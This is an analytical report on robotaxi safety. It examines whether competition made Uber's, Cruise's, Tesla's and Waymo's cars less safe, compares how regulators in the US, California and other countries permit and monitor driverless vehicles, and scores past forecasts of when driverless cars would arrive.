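Competition and growth targets very probably made Uber's driverless cars less safe. The company put one safety driver in each test car instead of two, which let it run more cars, and one of these drivers was watching her phone when the car killed a pedestrian. The evidence about Cruise and Tesla is much weaker. Waymo has expanded quickly since 2025 and filed four recalls in 2026, but its cars have been crashing less often per mile.

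### How a launch date can weaken testing

Companies often announce a launch before they have finished testing. If a rival then opens a service, or investors expect a certain number of cities by the end of the year, managers may bring the date forward or refuse to delay it. Engineers then have to fit their tests into the time left.

For example, to support a claim that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, a company needs them to meet about 3,000 closed lanes without entering any. If managers bring the launch forward and the cars meet only 1,000 without entering any, the company could still truthfully announce that they had passed every test, but the result would support only a claim of fewer than one in 330.

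Managers can also respond to a deadline by dropping a feature or missing the date, and neither makes the cars more dangerous. A public target alone is therefore weak evidence. Critics also need to show that the target changed a decision and that the decision increased the risk.

### Uber before the Tempe crash

Uber hoped to offer driverless rides to the public by the end of 2018 (The Verge, *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday’s fatal crash*), but it was far from ready. Company documents described in *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) show that in March its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver. Waymo had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but that could hardly explain a 430-fold gap.

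Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving division, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. Business Insider reported in 2018 that the division's leaders planned to impress him with a ride around April and then hold a public demonstration at the end of the year. Its account drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees.

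In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride at the demonstration. Two days later, several engineers said by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks later they restored some of its ability to swerve, but not the hard braking.

Business Insider saw both emails, so the order of events is well documented, but the motive is less clear. The engineers wrote that sudden manoeuvres could cause crashes and that an alert safety driver would already have acted in a real emergency. Employees suggested that the division also wanted to give Khosrowshahi a smoother ride. Both reasons may have mattered, but the engineers had probably been discussing such a large change for more than two days.

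The evidence about the second crew member is better because it comes from Uber. The company told the NTSB that using one person per car let it run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made the second person's job simple enough for the driver to do as well. Business Insider reported that the change doubled the miles two employees could cover. But with the driver alone, nobody was there to notice if they looked away, and they now had a screen to use while watching the road. Uber wanted more test miles, which could have made its cars safer later, but it got them by weakening the protection for people on the street.

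Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in test operations, emailed the division's head and six other executives and lawyers. He warned that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also complained that Uber kept safety drivers who repeatedly made mistakes, as The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reported. The email is strong evidence that senior staff had been warned, but five days is too short to tell whether they would have acted.

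Former employees also blamed the bonuses Uber paid for reaching milestones quickly. Uber told Business Insider that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. But Uber admitted in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If a company judges its software by how far a car goes without human help, its safety drivers may hesitate to take over. Bonuses for Uber's safety drivers depended on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, so Uber wasn't directly paying them to avoid taking over.

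Uber's leaders disputed Business Insider's account at a staff meeting. The division's head suggested that reporters had sought "sensational bits" from people who no longer worked there. Business Insider replied that its sources had all been employees on the day of the crash. They may still have had grievances, so the emails and Uber's statements to the NTSB deserve more weight than their descriptions of a "toxic culture".

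Pressure for a public success continued after the crash. In September 2018, the division's senior managers heard that they needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents Business Insider saw. Uber still returned to the road cautiously that December, so a deadline didn't always lead it to take more risk.

### Cruise and Tesla

GM told investors that Cruise could earn $1 billion in revenue in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise expanded from San Francisco to Phoenix, Austin and Houston. In November 2023, company insiders told The New York Times that Cruise had put speed ahead of safety.

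The outside investigation of Cruise gives only indirect support to the idea that competition and growth targets made its cars less safe. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but they were examining what Cruise told officials after the crash. The engineers didn't trace the technical faults to a launch date. Growth targets may have influenced the decision to keep the fleet running after the crash, but executives said they did so because the data didn't justify stopping.

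Tesla's targets were more public. In 2025, Elon Musk said its robotaxi service would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). Tesla missed that date by a wide margin. It kept safety monitors in its taxis for the first seven months, which suggests that it didn't base the timing of their removal on Musk's promise.

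The Cybercab launch is a better example of Tesla pressing ahead. Zoox obtained a federal exemption for its vehicles in August 2026 before it charged for rides. A month later, Tesla put the Cybercab into service after certifying for itself that the car met federal standards, and NHTSA opened an audit within a day. Koopman told International Business Times (*NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Hours After Austin Launch*) that he expected Tesla "to test the limits". But the audit concerns whether a car without pedals or mirrors complies with the standards, and a car could fail to comply without crashing more often. The argument that targets made Tesla's cars less safe rests on Musk's promises and the timing of the company's launches, with no internal evidence like Uber's.

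### The race in 2026

Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025). By September 2026 it was giving more than 500,000. Its percentage growth had slowed, but its weekly total was rising by about 15,000 rides each month, up from about 10,000 before April 2025.

Waymo's targets require much faster growth. Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana said in October 2025 that the company would reach one million rides a week by the end of 2026. "It is imperative that we scale," she said (Observer, *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next*, 2025). Semafor later reported that Waymo planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*).

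Uber is competing in robotaxis again, this time by buying other companies' driverless cars. It plans to spend $10 billion to have 2,000 in service by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*.

| Company | Target | Who stated it | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | One million rides a week by the end of 2026 | Mawakana | Over 500,000 (September 2026) |
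| Waymo | 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 | Unnamed people, to Semafor | 4,488 (November 2026) |
| Tesla | Service for half the US population by the start of 2026 | Musk | Eight US cities (November 2026) |
| Pony.ai | 3,500 cars by the end of 2026 | The company | 2,768 (end of September 2026) |
| Uber | 700 cars by the end of 2026 | Uber executives | No count given |

The Chinese companies increasingly want to operate in the same cities as Waymo. WeRide partnered with Singapore's ride-hailing company Grab, as Harvey reported, and Waymo has since announced plans to offer rides in Singapore. Baidu is testing in London, where Waymo had expected to offer rides in 2026. Pony.ai's fleet is growing quickly, but outsiders can't tell whether this growth has affected its safety because they don't have crash data as detailed as Waymo's.

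### More crashes or a higher crash rate?

A growing fleet can have more crashes even while each mile becomes safer. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

The most recent California figures also show a falling collision rate. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 18 per cent more than in the second, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its reported collisions of any severity fell from 291 to 201, or from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles, too large a drop to put down to chance. Cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, even as the fleet grew.

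However, the cars did nearly all the extra driving without passengers. Rides fell by 3 per cent, and the share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1 to 47.9 per cent. The cars drove more than 4 million additional empty miles, which would involve about three injury crashes at Waymo's average rate. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though Waymo may also have been preparing cars for new areas or distributing them poorly after the freeway pause. If the fleet outgrew demand, people on the street faced extra risk for very little extra transport.

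### Did expansion cause the recalls?

Waymo's school-bus recall in December 2025 was its fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It filed four more by the end of November 2026, about twice as many per year. But it had driven 171 million driverless miles in total by the end of 2025, and probably drove about 190 million more in the next 11 months. Its recall rate per mile therefore stayed roughly the same, at about one per 43 million miles before 2026 and one per 47 million since.

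Recalls are a crude measure, since one may follow a single incident and another dozens. Still, if Waymo had kept to the same streets, new faults should have become rarer per mile as engineers fixed the common ones. They didn't, perhaps partly because the company kept sending its cars into unfamiliar conditions.

The flood recall fits this explanation, because Waymo's expansion in Texas exposed a fault that may have been in the software since 2022. The school-bus fault came from a software update, and the hand-signal crash could have happened in any city where police direct traffic. Nothing published so far links either to a growth target.

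Freeways are the most suspicious case. Waymo opened them to the public in 2025, 20 months after getting permission, so that launch is hard to call rushed. Its return in July 2026 is more questionable. California trips had fallen in May and June, possibly because of the freeway pause, which gave Waymo a commercial reason to hurry back. That autumn its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times. But only the timing suggests that Waymo rushed, because it hasn't published the tests it ran before the return or any target it had to meet.

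Mawakana said that Waymo would "absolutely" slow its expansion if its safety record began to slip. She was speaking about its crash statistics, which have since improved. A promise based on those figures wouldn't require Waymo to slow down when its cars passed school buses or entered closed lanes without hurting anyone. Waymo did stop using freeways nationwide in November, but only after California had barred it from the state's freeways.

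### The case for competition

Moving slowly doesn't seem to have lost Waymo its lead. Google started the project in 2009, six years before Uber set up its self-driving division, and took 11 years to open driverless rides to the public. Waymo now has the largest American fleet. But Alphabet had the money to wait, and one success doesn't show that caution usually wins. Argo AI never had a crash like Uber's, but it closed because its owners stopped funding it.

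Competition also helps pay for safety work. Ramirez reported that Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion. Investors wouldn't have provided so much for a research project with no prospect of customers. The business pays for simulation and testing as well as cars.

Delaying driverless cars can also lead to deaths, if the cars would replace more dangerous human drivers. In California, Waymo's cars drove almost one mile empty for every mile with a passenger. Even with those empty miles, Waymo would cause about two-thirds fewer injury crashes at its average crash rate than the human drivers it replaced, if each passenger mile replaced one human-driven mile. This is a good argument for expanding a service that has already proved safe, but it doesn't justify letting the cars onto freeways before they can recognise a closed lane, because Waymo's crash statistics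 don't cover freeways.

Companies might also be careful because one firm's crash could turn the public against all of them. So far the damage to rivals seems limited. Waymo and GM kept testing after Uber's crash, and Waymo raised $5.6 billion a year after Cruise's crash. Even if rivals suffered, the company whose car crashed would bear only part of the harm, so it would have less reason to prevent the crash than the industry as a whole.

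Pressure to launch before competitors is a reason for companies to agree on minimum tests. If every operator had to show that its cars could handle 3,000 varied lane closures before opening freeways, none could launch earlier by stopping at 1,000. The industry's existing standards don't set such minimums; UL 4600, for example, has no pass mark.

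## How do governments permit, monitor and restrict driverless cars?

A company can put a driverless car on American roads without federal permission, as long as it certifies that the car meets federal vehicle standards. California, the UK, Germany, Japan and Chinese cities require some kind of permit. Neither approach has been enough on its own in the United States. California issued permits without catching the faults that later put Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes, and regulators who step in afterwards depend heavily on what companies tell them. In April 2026 California adopted rules that combine the two approaches, and by November it had used them to bar Waymo from its freeways.

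### Who decides, and on what evidence?

In the United States, the federal regulator, NHTSA, sets standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic law. That division worked while every car had a human driver. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) pointed out that when software drives, it isn't obvious who should judge how well it drives. NHTSA reports that it has started developing national "competency standards" for automated driving, but it hasn't finished them.

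| System | Who decides | Evidence | Who is liable | Driverless service today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | The maker certifies its own vehicle; NHTSA rules on exemptions | The maker's own tests and analysis; for Zoox's exemption, a showing of equal overall safety | The maker, for a false certificate; state law decides who pays after a crash | Yes |
| California | The DMV for driving; the Public Utilities Commission for carrying passengers | Test miles at each stage and a safety case | The permit holder answers for traffic violations; courts decide crash claims | Yes |
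| Texas, since May 2026 | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | The company's signed statements that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely | The owner of the driving system counts as the driver under traffic law | Yes |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises vehicles and licenses operators | A test of whether the car can drive itself safely and legally | An authorised company answers for the driving; insurers pay victims first | Tests in London; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
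| Germany, 2021 law | A federal authority approves the vehicle; a state authority approves the area | Technical documents, a safety plan and a remote human supervisor | The vehicle's keeper, through compulsory insurance | Trials, with safety drivers aboard as of 2025 |
| China | City governments, within national pilot rules | Staged tests on local roads | Varies; in Shenzhen the owner or manager pays first and can recover from the maker | Yes, in several large cities |
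| Japan, Level 4 permits since 2023 | A prefecture's public safety commission, once the transport ministry has approved the vehicle | An operating plan and a trained supervisor | Normally the operator | Yes, on a few short local routes |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Authorities in the countries that apply it | A safety case, an audit of the company, driving tests and reports after release | National law decides | Covers vehicles, not taxi services |

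The UK's law assigns responsibility most directly. The government will authorise a car only after a company accepts legal responsibility for how the car drives, so police and courts know from the start whom to pursue.

Texas requires a permit but asks for much less evidence than California, with no set number of test miles and no safety case. When the state's register became public in late May 2026, Tesla had 42 vehicles on it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), and 1,556 six months later. But Texas can suspend or restrict a company whose cars endanger the public, so the permit is more useful for acting against unsafe companies than for screening their cars beforehand.

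The European Union also limits how many driverless cars a maker can register, to 1,500 of one model a year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Tesla hopes to build a million Cybercabs a year in Germany from 2029, more than 600 times that limit, so it must expect either a change in the law or large exports.

The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum writes technical rules that countries can adopt, but the UN doesn't license taxi services. The forum had scheduled a 2026 vote on a rule for automated driving. Such a rule could spare carmakers from proving the same things separately in each country, though a city could still decide where the cars may carry passengers.

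### What self-certification means

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover a car's physical parts, such as its brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. A manufacturer checks its own car against the standards and certifies that it complies. It is not allowed to certify a car if it "has reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect", as NHTSA reminded Tesla in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026). NHTSA checks compliance only after certification, and it doesn't check every car.

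NHTSA had immediate doubts about the Cybercab. Tesla began commercial service with the car on 3 September 2026 and told the agency that the car met all applicable standards. NHTSA began an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Many reports date the audit to 4 September because the agency announced it then.

Whether Tesla's certificate is valid depends largely on which standards are "applicable" to the Cybercab. Under one federal standard, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has no permanent pedals. The agency's questions suggest two ways Tesla might defend its certificate. It could argue that a rule written for human drivers doesn't apply to a car that never has a human driver. Or it could have certified the car with a temporary steering wheel and pedals attached, then removed them. It would then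 have to explain why removing them didn't break another law, which forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

The argument about human drivers makes practical sense, since a brake pedal is useless without someone to press it. But Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that the agency had already stated publicly that a maker could not certify a car without a foot brake to this standard. In June 2026 the agency also proposed changing the brake standard for driverless cars, which would have been largely unnecessary if the standard already excluded them. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told International Business Times that he saw no "reasonable interpretation" under which the car could comply.

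The special order contained 21 requests, which a Tesla officer had to answer under oath. Failing to answer fully can cost up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, so the daily fine is a weak threat to a company of Tesla's size. The criminal penalty for falsifying or withholding information is more serious, at up to 15 years in prison.

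Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got 30 days, and answered by the new deadline of 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla's public reply was a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reported that the only substantial document outsiders can read is a 30-page guide for emergency crews. NHTSA's chief counsel can require Tesla to release more. At that point NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard, and Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* noted that an audit isn't an accusation of misconduct.

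While the agency waited, the number of Cybercabs on the Texas register rose from 45 to 822. Tesla also invited selected customers to buy one for personal use for $29,990, according to a Reuters report quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants To Sell You A Cybercab* (2026). Koopman had predicted that the legal question could take regulators years to resolve while the cars kept driving.

The audit doesn't test how the cars drive. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis don't raise the same question because they have pedals and mirrors.

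### Zoox asks permission

Like Tesla, Zoox certified its own vehicle, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. The agency opened an investigation in 2022 and ended it in August 2025, when it let Zoox run the vehicles as demonstrations. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all federal standards, according to Just Auto.

Zoox needed a broader exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle rules to charge for rides, and applied for it on 22 August 2025. The agency published the application in March 2026 and took public comments until 10 April (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The process took about 11 months, while Tesla's self-certification required no wait.

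NHTSA granted the exemption because it accepted that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met all the standards. It attached conditions, including "Operational Authorizations" that can allow Zoox to do more as its technology matures. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management (2026) that the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

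Waymo's fleet is far larger than Zoox's, but its cars have steering wheels and pedals, so it needs no exemption and isn't bound by these conditions. For example, it can use remote assistants in the Philippines, which Zoox's exemption would forbid. The agency had an unusual chance to supervise Zoox's driving because Zoox's cars lack pedals, but a lack of pedals is a poor guide to which fleet needs the most supervision.

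Federal permission also wasn't enough to start charging. Zoox still had to meet state requirements in Nevada and California, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

Tesla could gain a large advantage if its certificate stands. It could build as many Cybercabs as it liked, while Zoox, which asked for permission, would be limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. Musk has also said that Tesla plans a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. If the certificate stands, other makers would have little reason to apply for exemptions, unless the agency finishes rewriting its standards first. It has begun eight changes, including to the rules on brake pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors, but the old rules apply until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

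### How regulators learn about failures

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was driving, or had been within the previous 30 seconds. It covers driverless cars and Level 2 systems, but companies must report more kinds of crashes for driverless cars. The agency publishes the data, so outsiders can study Waymo's crashes in detail.

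At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. In June 2025 the agency extended this to five days. It also stopped requiring reports on minor driverless crashes that caused no more than $1,000 of damage. The data should now include fewer trivial crashes, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't prove that the cars became safer.

The extra four days may help a company send a more accurate first report if it is still finding out what happened. They wouldn't have solved the problem with Cruise, because its staff knew about the dragging before they filed the two reports that left it out.

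Companies can also ask the agency to keep parts of their reports confidential. Tesla reported eight Cybercab crashes in data released on 16 November 2026. Four involved driverless taxis at less than 5 mph. The other four involved test cars with human drivers, including one that hit another vehicle at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Soha reported that Tesla had blacked out the descriptions of all four test-car crashes.

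A bigger limitation is that the order covers only crashes. It doesn't require a report when a car enters a closed freeway lane or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. The agency opened its school-bus investigation only after seeing press reports.

The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage either, a gap that Brookings criticised in 2024.

Members of the public can prompt a review by petitioning the agency. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition received on 23 September 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones and including three links to video footage. The agency opened a review on 9 October, although nobody had reported a crash. By law, it has 120 days to grant or deny such a petition. If it grants one, it opens an ordinary defect investigation and can demand the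 company's data.

The NTSB investigates selected crashes in depth, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine a company or order a recall. In 2019, after the Uber crash, it recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept these assessments voluntary. The NTSB's detailed reports are still valuable. Without its investigation in Austin, outsiders might have blamed Waymo's software, rather than a remote assistant's wrong answer, when a car passed a school bus there.

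### What a recall adds

A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. The agency can order a recall after an investigation, but companies usually file one themselves. In an early recall for driverless software, Waymo updated its code and maps in June 2024 because its cars had trouble detecting and reacting to poles in or near the road.

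Robotaxi companies often file a recall after they have already fixed the cars. Waymo filed its school-bus recall about three weeks after it finished updating the cars, and its hand-signal recall about two weeks after. The five-day filing period begins when the company decides that it has a safety defect, so the company has considerable influence over when it must file.

These recalls therefore didn't lead to earlier repairs. Their main benefit was a public explanation of what had gone wrong, how many cars had the defect and what Waymo had changed. They also gave the agency a specific remedy to check, as it is now doing with the school-bus fix.

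### California's rules of 2026

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to offer a public service. A company testing cars must drive 50,000 miles at each stage and prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks, which the state previously barred, must complete 500,000 miles at each stage.

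The 50,000-mile requirement is a very weak test of safety. At Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco, about one injury crash every 150,000 miles, a human driver would have about a 71 per cent chance of covering that distance without one. Waymo's fleet drives that far in roughly two hours. The requirement may stop an unprepared company, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. Requiring a safety case is still an improvement on 2024, when Brookings found that no level of American government did so.

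Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must answer within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice carries no fine, but a company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. For a large fleet, losing access to some streets would be far more expensive than a traffic ticket. The effect of the notices depends largely on how many the DMV tolerates before it acts.

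The rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, one such call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. In an emergency, local officials can now close an area to driverless cars electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. That should work for cars that are still moving, but it might not have freed the cars that waited at dark signals during the power cut for answers from remote staff.

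Companies must also give the DMV more data, including their mileage, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. This fills several gaps in the federal order. A stuck car that holds up an ambulance may never appear in crash data, but companies must now report it to California. Hard braking is more difficult to interpret, because the car may have avoided a child or braked for an obstacle that wasn't there.

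The DMV can now restrict a service by location, speed, weather or number of cars. In 2023 it suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue. A smaller penalty is easier to justify, so regulators can act before anyone is hurt.

### Which incidents led to rules?

The failures that attracted the most attention didn't always change the law, and some of the most important rules came without a crash.

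| Incident | Official response | Did a general rule follow? |
|---|---|---|
| An Uber test car kills a pedestrian, 2018 | The NTSB recommends compulsory safety assessments | Not at federal level; California required a safety case in 2026 |
| San Francisco's emergency services complain about driverless cars, 2022–2023 | California passes a law on police notices and emergency zones in 2024 | Yes, in force since July 2026 |
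| A Cruise car drags a woman, 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permit | Probably influenced the 2026 rules |
| Waymo's cars pass school buses, from 2025 | Federal investigations and a recall | None so far |
| Waymo's cars enter closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Two recalls and a ban from California's freeways | None yet; the DMV used its new power |

California began work on its new regulations before the incidents that might seem to have prompted them. The new notices would have helped the San Bruno police who couldn't ticket a Waymo for its illegal U-turn in September 2025, but the state had passed the law behind the notices a year earlier. The state approved its 30-second rule only four months after the power cut, but the DMV had already published a draft of the new regulations in April 2025. The power cut therefore can't have been the reason the DMV began them, though it may have affected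 the final version.

The federal government loosened its reporting order in 2025 and started rewriting its standards for brakes and mirrors because officials wanted to remove obstacles for the industry, not because of a crash. The UK, Germany and Japan passed their main driverless-car laws before they had any large driverless taxi service. This let them decide who would be responsible before there were victims to compensate, but they had to guess which problems would matter most.

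### Permission first or action afterwards?

The strongest reason to require a permit is that someone checks the car before the company tests it around pedestrians, who can't opt out. A permit also gives the company a reason to write down its evidence that the car is safe. Uber's self-driving division had not done so, and it had no formal safety plan.

Officials can check the wrong things. Zoox had to show that its vehicle could do without a brake pedal, but that is little evidence that it will stop for a school bus. Morrison partly conceded this when he said the agency still wanted to "make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately".

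Approval can also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Brookings quoted a resident of Wuhan, China, who saw no need to worry much about driverless cars because "it must have passed safety approval". That confidence is reasonable only if approval required testing how the cars drive.

Delay also leads to more injury crashes if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. Suppose a new fleet would drive 10 million miles a year, all replacing miles driven by people. If it were as safe as Waymo's, a year's delay would mean about 31 more injury crashes. If it crashed twice as often as human drivers, the same delay would prevent about 38. By this rough calculation, making every company wait a year would reduce injury crashes only if at least 45 per cent of them were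 that dangerous and the rest were as safe as Waymo.

But new fleets are usually much smaller than that. One that drives 500,000 miles in its first year would prevent only one or two injury crashes in that time. Delaying a fleet for careful checks therefore does the least harm at the start, and a regulator can let the fleet grow as the evidence improves. The "Operational Authorizations" in Zoox's exemption work roughly this way.

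When regulators act afterwards, they can respond to what the cars actually do. This works best when failures are visible and do little harm, so there is time to correct them. For example, school staff, police and cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses before any had hit a child. This approach works badly when a company hides what happened, as Cruise did, or when a fault goes unnoticed until it kills someone.

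Regulators also need the power to respond to problems less serious than a crash. NHTSA can investigate a defect that has hurt nobody, but its main source of data covers only collisions, and its audit of the Cybercab hasn't slowed the car's expansion. California can act on near misses and patterns of traffic violations. According to KQED, Waymo must satisfy the DMV that it has corrected the problem before it can return to the state's freeways. In effect, Waymo must apply for permission again, and officials now know which kind of failure to ask about.

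## Why did forecasts of driverless cars miss, and what does that say about AI forecasts?

Most forecasts missed because people saw a car drive well for an hour and underestimated how much more work it would take to drive well for millions of miles. The forecast that Google co-founder Sergey Brin made in 2012 was three years too early, and the one Elon Musk made in 2015 was at least eight years too early. In 2022 several sceptics made the opposite mistake and wrote driverless cars off, two years after Waymo had opened a public service in Arizona. This history is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do risky work without supervision, but it's a poor guide to how fast AI will improve on tests.

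### Scoring the forecasts

Whether a forecast was right can depend on which report of it you read. When California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters in September 2012, Brin said "You can count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people could experience the cars, according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. But MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported that he expected them to be commercially available within a decade.

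The five-year version of Brin's forecast was wrong, because Waymo's public riders still had a safety driver with them in September 2017. The ten-year version was right if a paid taxi ride counts, but wrong if he meant a car that people could buy.

The table therefore scores each forecast as worded, counting it as right if the event happened by the stated date. "Driverless" means that nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, though remote staff may give advice. The Lyft wording comes from co-founder Zimmer's essay in *Lyft Co-Founder*. Understanding AI's *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated* reports Ford's target, and Rinehart (2024) reports GM's.

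| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, 2012 | "You can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people can experience it | September 2017 | Wrong; Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Google, January 2015 | Real people using test cars on public roads in two to five years | January 2020 | Right |
| Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Wrong |
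| Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | September 2021 | Wrong; Lyft closed its self-driving programme that year |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels on sale by 2021 | 2021 | Wrong |
| GM, 2018 | Mass production of cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019 | 2019 | Wrong |
| Waymo, 2018 | Orders for "up to" 20,000 Jaguars and "up to" 62,000 Chrysler minivans | 2020 for the Jaguars | Can't be scored; Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026 |
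| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Wrong; Tesla had none |
| Urmson, Aurora, June 2019 | A few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years | June 2024 | Right; Cruise alone recalled 950 in November 2023 |

Some of these forecasts are famous because they failed, so two correct out of eight isn't a fair estimate of the whole industry's accuracy. Urmson, who led Google's project before he co-founded Aurora, made both of the correct ones, and his predictions were much more modest than his rivals'. In 2015 he refused to say when there would be large numbers of driverless cars, according to Inquirer's *Google expects public in driverless cars in 2 to 5 years* (2015). In 2019 he expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*.

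Musk kept predicting that full autonomy was about two years away or less, even as his earlier dates passed. In 2015 he expected it in about two years. In 2017 he thought a driver would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, and in 2020, 2021 and 2023 he expected Tesla to solve the problem by the end of the year. If a forecaster is making progress on a problem, the expected wait should shrink by roughly a year each year. When it doesn't, the forecaster probably doesn't know how much work is left.

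Elon Musk's forecast that Tesla would offer "unsupervised" paid rides in Austin by June 2025 was much closer. Tesla opened the service on time but kept safety monitors in the cars for the first seven months.

### The sceptics missed too

In October 2022, Chafkin wrote in *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* that $100 billion of investment had produced little progress. The writer Cory Doctorow cited the article on his blog, Pluralistic, and claimed that "no one has come close to making an AV". That was already false, because Waymo had been carrying the public without safety drivers for two years. Chafkin's headline was also wrong as a forecast, since Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week within four years.

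Other sceptics made forecasts that are harder to score. Chris Mims of The Wall Street Journal wrote in 2021 that self-driving cars "could be decades away", which no arrival date can disprove. The headline of Etherington (2022), *It's time to admit self-driving cars aren't going to happen*, is much stronger than the article's forecast, which is that they won't happen at an "omnipresent scale" in its readers' lifetimes. Waymo's 15 cities are far short of that scale, and the forecast is still open.

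After California suspended Cruise in 2023, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated". But Cruise was only one company, and Waymo kept growing.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is a better record of scepticism because he dated his forecasts and scores them himself. He said in 2018 that driverless taxis wouldn't reach ten major US cities before 2025, and he was right. He also said they wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 cities in 2027 to prove him wrong.

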